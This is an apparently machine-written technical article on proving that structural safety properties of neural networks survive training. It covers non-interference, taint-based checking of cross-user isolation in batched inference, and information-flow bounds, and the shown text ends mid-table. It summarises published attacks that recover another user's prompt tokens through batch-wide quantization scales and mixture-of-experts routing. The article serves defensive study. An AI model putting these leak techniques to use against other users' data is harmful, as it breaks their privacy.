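# Certifying that an architectural safety property still holds after training

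## What it means for a structural property to survive training

A neural network learns most of its behaviour from examples, so its designers cannot predict everything it will do. Some designers respond by building safety into the network's structure. They may separate two parts so that neither can learn what the other holds, remove most of the connections so that people can trace the rest, divide the network into modules with separate jobs, or force all communication between two parts through a narrow channel. A structural property is a constraint like these on how the parts of a network connect or what may pass between them. Certifying such a property means giving evidence, of a stated strength, that it still holds after training.

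Evidence that a structural property survives training matters because training changes the network after it is designed. Every connection may stay where the designer put it, but the structure no longer serves its purpose if a module takes over part of a neighbouring module's function, or if a channel built for one kind of message starts to carry another. The methods for detecting these changes come from computer security, formal verification, machine learning and neuroscience, and they establish quite different things.

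### Weights, architecture and training

The smallest unit of a network, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write a layer of such neurons as

yᵢ = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)

Here xⱼ are the inputs, wᵢⱼ the weights, bᵢ an adjustable offset and f a simple nonlinear function. Often f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network passes data through many such layers in turn.

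A network's architecture specifies which operations occur and which feed into which, but not the values of the weights. The computation graph shows these operations and the data that passes between them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formally defines an architecture as a graph, a choice of function for each node, and a map from the connections to the entries of a list of parameters. Several connections may use the same entry, as in image networks that apply one small filter across a whole picture. Setting the parameters to a list of numbers θ turns the architecture into a specific network.

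Training chooses θ. It starts from random values and measures the network's error on examples with a loss function L. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and takes a step that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the numbers are very different and the graph is the same. Nothing in the update refers to the designer's reasons for choosing that graph, unless someone has written them into the loss.

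Some training methods change which connections exist. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained two small sub-networks with an algorithm called Deep R, which keeps the number of active connections between them constant. When a connection's strength falls to zero, the algorithm makes it dormant and activates another at random. Training with Deep R therefore preserves a property like "at most 100 connections cross the boundary", but it might not preserve "these two neurons have no connection" from one step to the next.

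### Four structural properties

Isolation has its standard definition in computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea of non-interference for machines with several users. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it: one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second later sees. The test is to run the machine on a full sequence of commands, run it again with the first party's commands deleted, and compare what the second party observes. An ordinary feedforward network receives its whole input at once, which leaves nothing to delete, so Wurm compares two inputs instead. With the input divided into a public and a secret part, a network N satisfies non-interference when

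for all x and x′: if x and x′ have the same public part, then N(x) = N(x′).

For two branches A and B, the property survives training if changing only B's input never changes A's output. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs, because a single run can't reveal one.

Sparsity is the fraction p = (connections present) / (connections possible). A designer can impose it with a mask, a table of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights. A weight multiplied by zero counts as zero whatever training does to it.

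Structural modularity compares the connections inside modules with those that chance would give. The usual measure, which Béna and Goodman adapt to directed connections, is

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), summed over pairs of neurons in the same module.

M is the total number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if neurons i and j are connected and 0 if not, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that they would be connected if the connections were shuffled at random while each neuron kept the same number. For two modules of equal size, each fully connected internally and joined by a fraction p of the possible connections between them, the formula reduces to Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]. Q falls from ½ when no connections link the modules (p = 0) to 0 when every possible connection is present (p = 1).

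Bounded information flow puts a number on what a bottleneck can carry. If the signal z in the channel can take at most K different values, then the information it gives about the input x obeys

I(x; z) ≤ log₂ K bits.

Eight binary signals can take 256 values, so they carry at most eight bits per use. This bound limits the total information reaching the far side only if there is no other path. Rushby calls this condition channel control and illustrates it with a device that encrypts network traffic. Message bodies pass through an encryption unit, headers pass through a plain channel because the network must read them, and no other route may connect the two sides. Rushby notes in a footnote that what these components must do is a separate problem. An encryption unit that copied its input to its output unchanged would still satisfy the channel-control policy.

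### Three kinds of claim

An all-weights guarantee has the form "for every θ and every input x, the property holds", and it follows from the computation graph. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) gives an example from geometry, with networks whose outputs satisfy certain topological constraints at any parameter value because the constraints are built into the architecture. Training, whether initial or later, cannot break such a guarantee as long as it does not change the computation graph, because it only selects one θ from a set that the guarantee covers entirely.

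A fixed-weights guarantee has the form "for these weights θ and every input x in a stated set, the property holds". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracts circuits (small sub-networks that account for some behaviour) from trained vision networks and proves properties of them over continuous regions of input, whereas ordinary testing covers only sampled points. The proof applies only to the weights it was run on, so it must be run again after any further gradient step.

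Deciding whether a given ReLU network satisfies non-interference can also take a lot of computation. Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. This is a good reason to want non-interference to follow from the graph. Wurm makes the same point about monotonicity, the requirement that, say, a credit risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. If a network is monotone by construction, a check of its form replaces a hard search. Wurm also defines an intermediate case, safety for every θ within a small box around the trained values. This case suits faults in memory chips, but it would cover further training only if someone could show that the weights stay inside the box.

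A functional claim concerns what a component does or what its signals mean. In a concept bottleneck, each signal in a narrow channel should stand for a concept that people can name, but the graph fixes only the number of signals, not their meaning. Quantifying over weights doesn't help until someone has defined the function, and researchers define it in different ways.

"Modular" can refer to any of these. If a mask divides a network into two blocks with a fixed set of cross-connections, then Q, counted over the connections that the mask permits, is the same at every θ. Calling this network "modular" is therefore an all-weights statement.

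*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) uses "modular" to describe a property measured in the trained weights. In its experiment, a fully connected network learned to compute a separate function of each of four inputs. With ordinary training, the network mixed the inputs in its hidden layers and separated them at the end. When the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activity, the weights settled into four clusters, one for each input. This clustering is a property of one set of parameter values θ. The graph still permits every connection between clusters, later training may strengthen those connections again, and a weight close to zero still lets a little signal through.

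A network can be structurally modular without its modules doing different jobs. Béna and Goodman gave each of two sub-networks an image of a handwritten digit and asked the whole network to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the digits had the same parity. The sub-networks needed to exchange only one bit, so each could have specialised in its own digit. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks remained. At Q = 0.35, which most people would call strongly modular, there was little or no specialisation. With smaller modules, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialisation even above Q = 0.4. These are toy networks, but they are still counterexamples to inferring function from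 structure.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call a network functionally modular if disabling one part of its activity harms task 1 and spares task 2, and disabling another part does the reverse. In one recurrent network trained on several tasks, dividing the neurons into two sets separated the tasks poorly, with a separation score of 0.00 for the standard grouping and 0.08 for the best grouping a search found. The score rose to 0.37 after they allowed a rotation of the activity, which let a "part" be a direction spread across many neurons, so whether that network is modular depends on what counts as a part.

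A structural property can still be defined precisely. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid decomposition of a classifier by how often the recombined parts disagree with the original on inputs near the decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another. The parts must also overlap little, and each must be smaller than the whole. Language models largely passed and vision models frequently failed, a difference that their architectures alone would not have revealed.

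### Two branches and a shared normalisation

A small example shows how easily an all-weights guarantee can disappear. Branch A computes a signal a from its own input with its own weights, and branch B computes b from another input with other weights. No connection joins them. The formula for a contains no term from B, so non-interference holds for every θ and every input. The gradient of A's error with respect to B's weights is exactly zero, and training cannot connect the two. (A loss that mixes both outputs can still leave traces of B's training examples in A's weights. Non-interference concerns the inputs at run time and does not cover that route.)

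Now the designer adds a normalisation step to keep the signals at a steady size. The method of Zhang and Sennrich, RMSNorm, divides every signal in a layer by the root mean square of them all. It is a routine choice: according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most contemporary large language models use it. With both branches in one layer, and leaving out the adjustable scale factor, A's output becomes

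y = a / √((a² + b²) / 2).

Let a = 3. If b = 4, the divisor is √12.5 ≈ 3.54 and A's output is 0.85. If b = 0, the divisor is √4.5 ≈ 2.12 and the output is 1.41. B's input has changed A's output, so isolation no longer holds, even though the branches share no weights and every cross-weight is still zero. Any measure computed from the weight matrices, including Q, gives the same value as before.

The leak is large enough that anyone who knows a can solve for b² = a²(2/y² − 1) and recover the size of B's signal exactly, though not its sign. Training can now use this leak too. At a = 3 and b = 4, the output changes by about −0.14 per unit of b, so an error at A's output leads training to adjust B's weights, and B can learn to signal to A through the size of its signal.

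Some weights and inputs hide the problem. If B's weights and offsets are all zero, then b is always zero, and isolation holds for those fixed weights θ. When a is zero, A's output is zero whatever the value of b, so a tester who tried only such inputs would miss the problem.

Normalising each branch separately would close the leak. *K2-Horizon* (2026) stabilises training with a version of RMSNorm that divides the signals into groups and gives each group its own divisor. This version would restore the all-weights guarantee here if each group stayed within one branch, but a group that spanned more than one branch would reopen the leak. Each branch would also need several signals, because a lone signal divided by its own size is always 1 or −1.

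Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, found the same fault in published models. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. Some models convert their numbers to eight bits as they run and set the scale from the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so one user's extreme value changes the rounding of another user's data. The researchers traced each user's data through the computation graph, a technique known as taint analysis, and found such leakage in 269 models. They note that it may be hard to exploit.

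Isolation depends on the paths that data can take through the graph, including paths through operations that have no weights. Sharing weights does not by itself break isolation, since users in a batch share every weight in the model and, in a sound design, their data never meet. The data in the two branches do meet, even though the branches share no weights.

### What a certificate has to state

A certificate has to specify the object examined, the property, the inputs covered and the assumptions, because the word "isolated" alone leaves out most of what a reader needs. Küchler and colleagues set a good example by specifying all four for the 361 models they proved free of leakage between users.

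Küchler and colleagues verify non-interference between users in the same batch. They check the computation graph in ONNX, a standard file format, rather than the compiled program that a server runs. The proof covers all input values but only one fixed set of input dimensions. An attacker could hide a leak that appears only at another batch size or text length, so they ask operators to check every variant the operators deploy. They assume that the server assembles batches and returns answers correctly, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that whatever handles stored state outside the graph leaks nothing. They treat the shapes of inputs and outputs as public. They also exclude timing, so the certificate doesn't rule out a user learning something from how long a reply takes.

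Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* list three assumptions implicit in Goguen and Meseguer's original model: the machine starts with nothing sensitive in it, information enters only through commands, and users learn only from outputs. A trained network may not satisfy the first, since its weights may hold private training data before it receives any input. Even a proof about architecture can depend on a step outside the formal argument. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* relies on the fact that softmax, which turns scores into proportions, always gives positive values, and states that this step is not formalised. That fact is elementary in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds a small enough proportion to zero.

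Exact non-interference, which requires that the output not depend on the secret at all, suits a graph, where a path either exists or does not. Wurm argues that it is the wrong specification for a trained model whose graph does have a path. If the secret had any correlation with the rest of the training data, the network will have learned some dependence on it and will fail the test, even though the effect on the output is usually negligible. People usually want to know that the output does not depend *appreciably* on the secret. That property is one level harder to decide in the standard ranking of hard problems, and it calls for a number, whereas exact non-interference needs only a yes or no.

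### Upper and lower bounds on leakage

Leakage is the amount of information that crosses a boundary designed to stop it. It is usually impossible to compute exactly for a large network, but proofs give upper bounds, and successful attacks and probes give lower bounds.

In the example with two branches, suppose a is still 3 and known to the observer, and b is −4, 0 or 4 with equal probability. Before seeing the output, the observer's uncertainty about b is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Tracing the graph reveals a path from b to A's output but not how much information it carries, so the trace can only establish that the leak is at most the full 1.58 bits. The actual leak is 0.92 bits, because −4 and 4 both give an output of 0.85 while 0 gives 1.41, so the output reveals only whether b is zero.

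A probe is a small model trained to recover b from A's output. If it learns to separate 0.85 from 1.41, it demonstrates 0.92 bits of leakage, up to sampling error. A probe that used only the sign of the output would demonstrate no leakage, because the output is always positive. Zero is then a true lower bound but a useless one, because the actual leakage could still be anything up to the proven limit.

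A proof has to cover every input in its scope and every way of reading the output, including ways nobody has thought of. It often overstates leakage because it counts paths that the signals never use. An attack shows only one way of reading the output that works, and a better attacker may extract more. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, and its weight depends on how good the attacker was. A successful attack disproves exact isolation, because a single pair of inputs is enough to refute it.

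Proofs err in the opposite direction, by overestimating leakage. If b could only be −4 or 4, A's output would be the same for both values, so nothing would leak, but the trace would still show a path. A checker like this is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, though it may reject a true one. Its upper bound on leakage holds only under the certificate's assumptions, so a channel they exclude, such as timing, can carry more than the bound allows.

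## Tracing the computation graph to prove isolation

If no path in the computation graph leads from one party's input to another's output, isolation holds for every value of the weights.

### Why a missing path proves independence

Call the inputs of two parties x₁ and x₂, and suppose that no path leads from x₂ to the first party's output y₁. Take only the operations that lead to y₁, in the order in which the network performs them. Each one computes

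hᵥ = fᵥ(the values that feed into v, θ).

The first of these operations can receive only x₁, fixed constants and weights, because if it received x₂ there would be a path from x₂ to y₁. The second can receive those things and the first operation's result, which itself depends only on them. The same reasoning carries over to each later operation, up to the output, so

y₁ = F(x₁, θ),

and x₂ appears nowhere in F. Changing x₂ therefore cannot change y₁.

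The argument doesn't depend on the value of θ, so it holds for random weights, trained weights and weights chosen to cause a leak. It does assume that θ stays the same whatever the second party sends. A system that kept updating its weights from users' requests could pass information from one user to the next through θ, and the graph of a single pass would not show that route.

### Hard masks and causal attention

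A hard mask M of zeros and ones removes paths from a layer, which then computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ (plus an offset, before the nonlinear function).

Where Mᵢⱼ = 0, input j contributes nothing to output i, as long as the mask stays fixed and the network applies it on every pass. If a designer only sets the unwanted weights to zero at the start, the first training step can change them.

Proving isolation requires checking the layers' masks together. If the first layer's mask connects input 2 to hidden neuron 5, and the second layer's mask connects hidden neuron 5 to output 1, then input 2 reaches output 1, although neither mask joins them directly. Each entry of the matrix product M₂M₁ counts the routes from one input to one output through both layers, so isolation requires a zero in the entry for output 1 and input 2. A deeper network needs the product of all its masks, and connections that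 skip a layer add routes that this product does not count.

Causal attention uses a mask to keep later words from influencing earlier ones. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, each position i collects a weighted average of signals vⱼ from other positions:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The scores sᵢⱼ come from the trained weights and the text. For every position j after i, the mask replaces the score with −∞. Since exp(−∞) = 0, position j adds nothing to the average or to the sum in the denominator. The output at position i therefore depends only on positions 1 to i. The next layer applies the same mask to inputs that already have this restriction, so the property holds at any depth. This is non-interference in one direction only, since earlier tokens are meant to influence later ones.

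If the model computed the proportions aᵢⱼ before setting the forbidden ones to zero, the later tokens would still contribute to the denominator. Suppose position 1's scores for itself and for position 2 are both 0. Its weight on itself is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the second token changes so that its score is 2, that weight falls to 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The forbidden token has changed the first position's result in the same way as it would through a shared normalisation.

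A penalty is not a mask either. Subtracting 10 from the forbidden scores multiplies their influence by about 0.000045, but training can raise the scores by 10 and cancel it. (Many programs use a very large negative number instead of −∞, and whether that is as safe depends on how the computer rounds.)

### The Batch Isolation Checker

People can trace paths by hand in a small network, but a modern language model's graph has thousands of operations, so Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker to trace paths automatically. The attacks that motivated the checker add a few hidden operations to a model's graph, and these operations let one user read or alter the results of other users in the same batch.

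The checker uses taint analysis, a technique from software security. In *Dynamic Taint Analysis with Label-Defined Semantics*, Kreindl, Bonetta and colleagues describe the version for running programs, which labels certain values and passes the label on to every value derived from them. Küchler and colleagues do the analysis before deployment. Complicated branching in ordinary software usually limits such an analysis to finding possible leaks, but a neural network's graph branches so little that the analysis can prove there are no leaks.

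The checker first gives each user in the batch a label, such as 1 for the first user and 2 for the second. It gives the model's weights and other constants a neutral label because they don't belong to any user.

It then builds a shadow tensor for every tensor, or array of numbers, in the graph. The shadow has the same shape, but each position holds a label recording which users' inputs might have influenced the number there. The outputs also get expected labels, which mark the user who should receive each part.

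Next, the checker goes through the graph and applies a rule for each type of operation:

- An operation on single numbers, such as ReLU, leaves each label as it is.
- An operation on pairs of numbers, such as addition, combines the two labels.
- An operation that merges many numbers into one, such as taking a maximum or multiplying matrices, combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result.
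- An operation that only rearranges numbers rearranges their labels in the same way.
- An operation that picks out or overwrites particular positions needs a custom rule, because the choice of position can itself reveal something.

The custom rules are needed because information can flow even when no number is copied. If user 2's input decides which of user 1's two values the model returns, user 1 can learn something about user 2 from the returned value. Küchler and colleagues therefore track these control dependencies as well as direct ones. They also flag values that the model draws at random. If a fixed constant determines which position an operation reads, the rule can track that exact position, but if the position is random, the rule must account for every position the operation could read.

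The obvious way to store a label would be as a set of users. A batch of 64 users would then need 64 bits for every number in the model, one for each user who might have influenced it. Küchler and colleagues store only the smallest and largest user numbers in the set. They combine two labels with the operation

(min₁, max₁) ⋆ (min₂, max₂) = (min(min₁, min₂), max(max₁, max₂)).

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), and combining it with any other label leaves that label unchanged. Exactly one user influenced a value if its minimum equals its maximum, and at least two did if the minimum is smaller. The pair does not record which users lie between the minimum and maximum, so users 1 and 5 get the same label as users 1, 3 and 5. The check still works because the value is mixed in either case.

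Combining labels can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so a mixed label stays mixed no matter how many operations follow.

At the end, the checker compares each output element's label with the expected one. The label must name only one user, and it must be the right user. If a model swapped two users' answers, each label would still name only one user, but the wrong one.

### A batch of two users

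Suppose user 1 sends the numbers 2 and 5, and user 2 sends 7 and 1. The model multiplies each number by a trained weight w = 3, then adds up the results for each user.

| Step | User 1's values | Label | User 2's values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 5 | (1, 1) | 7, 1 | (2, 2) |
| Multiply by w = 3 | 6, 15 | (1, 1) | 21, 3 | (2, 2) |
| Add up each user's numbers | 21 | (1, 1) | 24 | (2, 2) |

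The weight has the neutral label, so multiplying by it doesn't change any labels. User 1's result has the label (1, 1), as the checker requires, and the model passes.

Now suppose that a programmer adds along the wrong dimension of the array, so that the model sums the users' first numbers together. The result is 6 + 21 = 27, with the label

(1, 1) ⋆ (2, 2) = (min(1, 2), max(1, 2)) = (1, 2).

If the model returns 27 to user 1, the checker finds (1, 2) instead of the required (1, 1) and reports a leak. The leak is real because user 1 knows that 6 of the 27 came from their own input, so they can subtract it and divide by 3 to recover user 2's 7.

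The labels don't depend on the value of w, so if a model passes, the proof still holds after retraining as long as the graph and the constants that determine where data goes stay the same. If w were 0, nothing would leak, but the checker would still report the mixed label. Although this would be a false alarm for those weights, the warning would be correct for the architecture because a single training step could make w nonzero.

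If a designer used the same rules to check two branches of a network instead of two users, the check would fail when the branches share one matrix and are separated only by a hard mask. The matrix rule combines the labels of everything that enters a row of the multiplication, including inputs that the mask multiplies by zero, so the branches' labels would mix. The designer would have to write the branches as two separate multiplications or add a rule that accounts for fixed zeros.

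### A survey of 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 546 repositories there at the time, they took all 519 whose licences allowed it. Many contained the same model at several levels of numerical precision, so they kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit versions, which left 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

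| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leakage between users | 361 | 21% |
| Found leaking | 269 | 16% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 63% |

The largest group consists of files that got no result because they failed at one of several steps. Each file first had to pass an ONNX validity check. The researchers then had to fix every adjustable input size and work out the size of every tensor in the graph. They also had to establish whether the model processed batches and, if so, which dimension of its inputs and outputs separated the users. Finally, the checker needed a rule for every operation in the graph.

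The survey therefore leaves open whether the 1,050 files are safe. Some may handle one request at a time, so leaks between requests in a batch are not a concern. Others may use a single unsupported operation in a graph that is otherwise fine. The survey therefore doesn't show that 84% of the files don't leak, or that only 21% are safe. Among the 630 files with a verdict, 57% passed, but this share does not apply to models in general, because the researchers deliberately included 8-bit files and a method of producing 8-bit numbers caused the leaks.

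Many of the missing verdicts should be easier to get in practice, because an engineer who deploys a model already knows which dimension holds the batch. The researchers had to guess what the inputs meant from their names and check special cases by hand. Each version of a model needs only one check, and even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server without a GPU.

### Dynamic quantization over the whole batch

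All the leaks that the survey found came from one ordinary operation, called DynamicQuantizeLinear in ONNX. It performs dynamic quantization, the conversion of numbers to fewer bits as the model runs, and sets the scale from the whole batch. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the formulas for an array X that holds the whole batch:

α = (max X − min X) / 255, β = −round(min X / α),

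X_q = round(X/α + β), limited to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

The scale α is the size of one rounding step. Suppose user 1's values run from 0 to 1 and include 0.40. If user 2's values lie in the same range, then α = 1/255, and 0.40 becomes the whole number 102, which stands for exactly 0.400. If user 2's largest value is 10, then α = 10/255, and the same 0.40 from user 1 becomes 10, which stands for about 0.392.

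Taking the maximum of X combines both users' labels, so α has the label (1, 2). Dividing by α then gives that label to every number in the array. This time the mixed label reflects a real dependence, which training does not remove because the operation that mixes the users has no weights.

Foerster and colleagues measured how much this leak can reveal. They tested three small language models, with 1 million to 135 million parameters, on batches with one attacker and one victim. In the runs that finished within four hours, the attacker recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the victim's tokens. On text very different from what the model had learned, only 8% to 12% of runs finished in time.

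The results on images were more mixed. When the victim's exact picture of a digit was among the attacker's candidates, the attacker identified it every time with a well-chosen input. Otherwise, the attacker guessed the digit correctly in 10% to 16% of runs, compared with 10% by chance.

The leak in the graph is certain, but it is less clear whether such an attack would work against a commercial service, or how much an outsider could extract from a busy server. Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to one service 20 times, at a setting that should have made the answers identical, and the probabilities still varied from run to run. This variation could hide the small differences that the attack relies on.

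Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak from the graph, because a scale computed from one user's token has only that user's label. Most programs for serving language models already do this for 8-bit integers, and it can be faster and more accurate. A scale that engineers fix in advance is also safe, because it is a constant.

The risky setting, a single scale for the whole array, is still common elsewhere. Foerster and colleagues found that it is the default in one 8-bit floating-point mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and in the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang, another serving program, offers it as an option. A model that passes the check can start to leak when an operator turns on one of these settings, because that changes the graph.

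### Expert-choice routing

Some language models make users compete for parts of the network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each token suits each expert. Only a few experts process each token, which saves computation. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to use the scores. In token choice, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. In expert choice, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed number.

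Expert choice keeps all the experts equally busy, but it compares tokens with one another. In the version that Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, study, the comparison covers the whole batch, and each expert takes

K = (B × L × γ) / N

tokens, where B is the number of requests in the batch, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token.

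If two users send one token each to two experts with γ = 1, each expert takes K = 1 token. Suppose the router scores user 1's token 0.6 for expert 1 and 0.4 for expert 2, and user 2's token 0.5 for both. Expert 1 takes user 1's token and expert 2 takes user 2's. If user 2 instead sends a token with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, expert 1 takes that token and expert 2 takes user 1's. The two experts have different weights, so user 1 generally gets a different result from the same input.

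The dependence comes from ranking the scores. A taint rule must treat the outcome of a ranking as influenced by everything ranked, so the choice of expert and the chosen expert's output both have the label (1, 2), regardless of what the experts have specialised in.

Yona and colleagues showed that the dependence can reveal a user's text. They put an expert-choice router into the first two blocks of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that normally uses token choice, and recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a common English word. The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the model, controlled how the server arranged the batch and could repeat queries with the victim's message in place. The researchers also limited the guesses to 27 characters and rounded the router's weights so that ties would occur. The experiment shows that isolation fails for this design, but it is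 little help in estimating how much a real service would leak.

Token choice avoids the competition only if every expert can accept every token sent to it. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) examined token choice with a limit on the number of tokens per expert in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. Experts accept tokens in batch order, and once an expert is full, the layer drops further tokens meant for it or sends them elsewhere. What earlier users sent can therefore keep a later user's tokens from reaching their chosen expert.

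Mixtral does not limit the number of tokens per expert by default, and the attack does not work on it. Hayes and colleagues added a limit of 38 tokens per expert, for a batch of 96 tokens, and asked the model for 1 + 1. When tokens from the other requests filled one expert, the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack stopped working once each expert could take half the tokens in the batch. A limit of half the batch is still unsafe because the other requests held 84 of the 96 tokens, enough to fill an expert of that size if the router sent them there. Only a limit as large as the whole batch removes the dependence on other requests.

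Dynamic quantization can let requests in a batch affect one another even in a model without mixture-of-experts layers, contrary to what Yona and colleagues claim. This is a good reason to trace each model's graph instead of relying on a list of architectures believed to be safe.

Expert choice also breaks the guarantee of causal attention. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out that an expert that ranks all the tokens in a text compares early tokens with later ones, which don't exist yet during generation. Some designers fix this by ranking only the current tokens of different texts against one another. This restores causality within each text but makes different users' tokens compete again. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes the privacy concern when the texts belong to different people.

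*Expert Threshold Routing* proposes comparing each token's score with a running-average cutoff instead of with other tokens' scores. If the cutoff stays fixed while the model serves users, it is a constant with the neutral label, and each token's route depends only on that token and the text before it. If the average kept updating from live requests, one user's requests would again affect the routing of other users' tokens, through the shared cutoff.

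According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), most current language models use token choice rather than expert choice because it lets them route each token from its current state, without waiting for later tokens or solving an assignment problem for the whole batch. Routing each token this way also keeps one user's tokens from affecting another's, provided that no limit on the experts makes tokens compete for them.

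### False alarms

A sound checker can still raise false alarms. The simplest comes from a graph that computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ − x₂.

In exact arithmetic, y₁ always equals x₁ and reveals nothing about user 2. The checker combines (1, 1) with (2, 2) at the addition and gets (1, 2). Subtracting x₂ combines (1, 2) with (2, 2) and gives (1, 2) again. The label is still mixed at the output, so the checker reports a leak. It tracks where data has been and does not do the algebra that would show the two terms cancelling. (On a real computer, rounding may leave a trace of x₂ behind, in which case the alarm would be correct.)

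A better checker could recognise this pattern and simplify it, but there would always be others it missed. Wurm showed that checking exact non-interference is co-NP-complete for trained ReLU networks, so a checker that was always fast and never wrong could exist only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The Batch Isolation Checker is fast because it allows false alarms.

False alarms matter less here than they might elsewhere. There is no legitimate reason to mix different users' data, so a designer can usually rewrite the flagged part to keep the data separate. Wurm shows that an existing tool for testing whether two networks are equivalent can decide non-interference without modification. Where rewriting is impractical, the tool could show that a small flagged component is safe, though only for its current weights and with computation that may grow exponentially.

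### Shapes, operations and faults outside the graph

The checker needs to know the size of every tensor in advance. It cannot handle a model whose tensor sizes depend on the data, or one that builds its graph as it runs. New operations also appear faster than people write rules for them. When a rule is missing, the user gets no verdict, which is inconvenient but safe.

A wrong rule would be worse, because the checker could then certify a model that leaks. Küchler and colleagues prove that their way of combining labels never turns a mixed label back into a single one. That proof does not show that each rule describes its operation correctly, and the rules are most complicated for operations that move data between positions. Their code is public, so others can inspect it.

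The certificate also assumes that the server handles everyone's data correctly before and after the model runs. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where this assumption failed. In 2023, a fault in ChatGPT's caching system showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. In the paper's own test, the researchers took over a server running vLLM and had two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduce themselves at the same time. Both got a reply that greeted Alice. The server had run legitimate operations on the wrong user's stored data, which no inspection of the model's graph would have revealed.

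Their system, GIFT, tracks ownership while the server runs. It encrypts each user's data with a separate key, so the serving software handles only encrypted data. A small trusted program decrypts the data for the graphics processor and records who owns each region of the processor's memory. The researchers work out in advance how each permitted operation moves data, and the trusted program applies those rules as the operations run, to keep private data from ever having two owners. GIFT and a version that also protects against the machine's operator served 4% to 10.7% fewer requests. A graph check adds no overhead at run time, but it cannot catch these faults.

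The proof also assumes that the running program matches the graph. Software often rewrites an ONNX graph to make it faster, so the graph that runs is no longer the one the checker examined. *DiTOX* (2025) presents a tool that looks for faults in the standard program for this rewriting by testing whether models still give the same outputs afterwards. Running the Batch Isolation Checker on the rewritten graph would cover these changes, but not those made by the compiler that turns the graph into machine instructions.

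Neither the checker nor GIFT covers timing. Foerster and colleagues cite an attack by Wu and colleagues that reconstructed earlier users' prompts from response times. The attack worked because the server answered sooner when someone resent text it had already partly stored. It would work even if the model's outputs satisfied non-interference exactly.

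## Limits that an architecture sets on information and serial reasoning

Many designs need a path between two parts. For example, a planning model has to send its plan to the model that will act on it, and a language model has to reread the text it has written. A taint check would flag both paths but would not measure how much information flows through them. The computation graph can give upper limits on how many bits can cross a channel and how many steps of computation can happen before a result has to appear as human-readable text.

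### The data-processing inequality

Let x be the sender's data, z the signal in the channel and y anything that the receiver computes. If the receiver learns about x only through z, then

I(x; y) ≤ I(x; z) ≤ log₂ K,

where I(x; z) is the average number of bits that z reveals about x. The second step is the earlier bound for a signal with K possible values. The first is the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Its proof counts what z and y together reveal about x in two different orders:

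I(x; z) + I(x; y | z) = I(x; y) + I(x; z | y).

By the chain rule, I(x; z) + I(x; y | z) = I(x; y) + I(x; z | y). The term I(x; y | z) is the information y adds about x once z is known, and it equals zero because the receiver made y from z alone. Since I(x; z | y) can't be negative, I(x; y) can't exceed I(x; z). Training may teach the receiver to use the signal better, but the receiver can never recover more information about x than the channel delivered.

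The proof works for any weights θ, so this is an all-weights guarantee, provided that z is the only route. If the receiver already has information s about x, the bound limits what the channel adds to it: I(x; y | s) ≤ log₂ K. The limit applies to each use of the channel, so ten messages can carry ten times as much as one.

A few bits can still matter a great deal. If training has stored a million customer records in the receiver's weights, the sender needs only 20 bits to identify one, and the receiver can then print the whole record.

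### Tokens, noisy signals and exact vectors

The limit depends heavily on what kind of signal the channel carries.

| Channel | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
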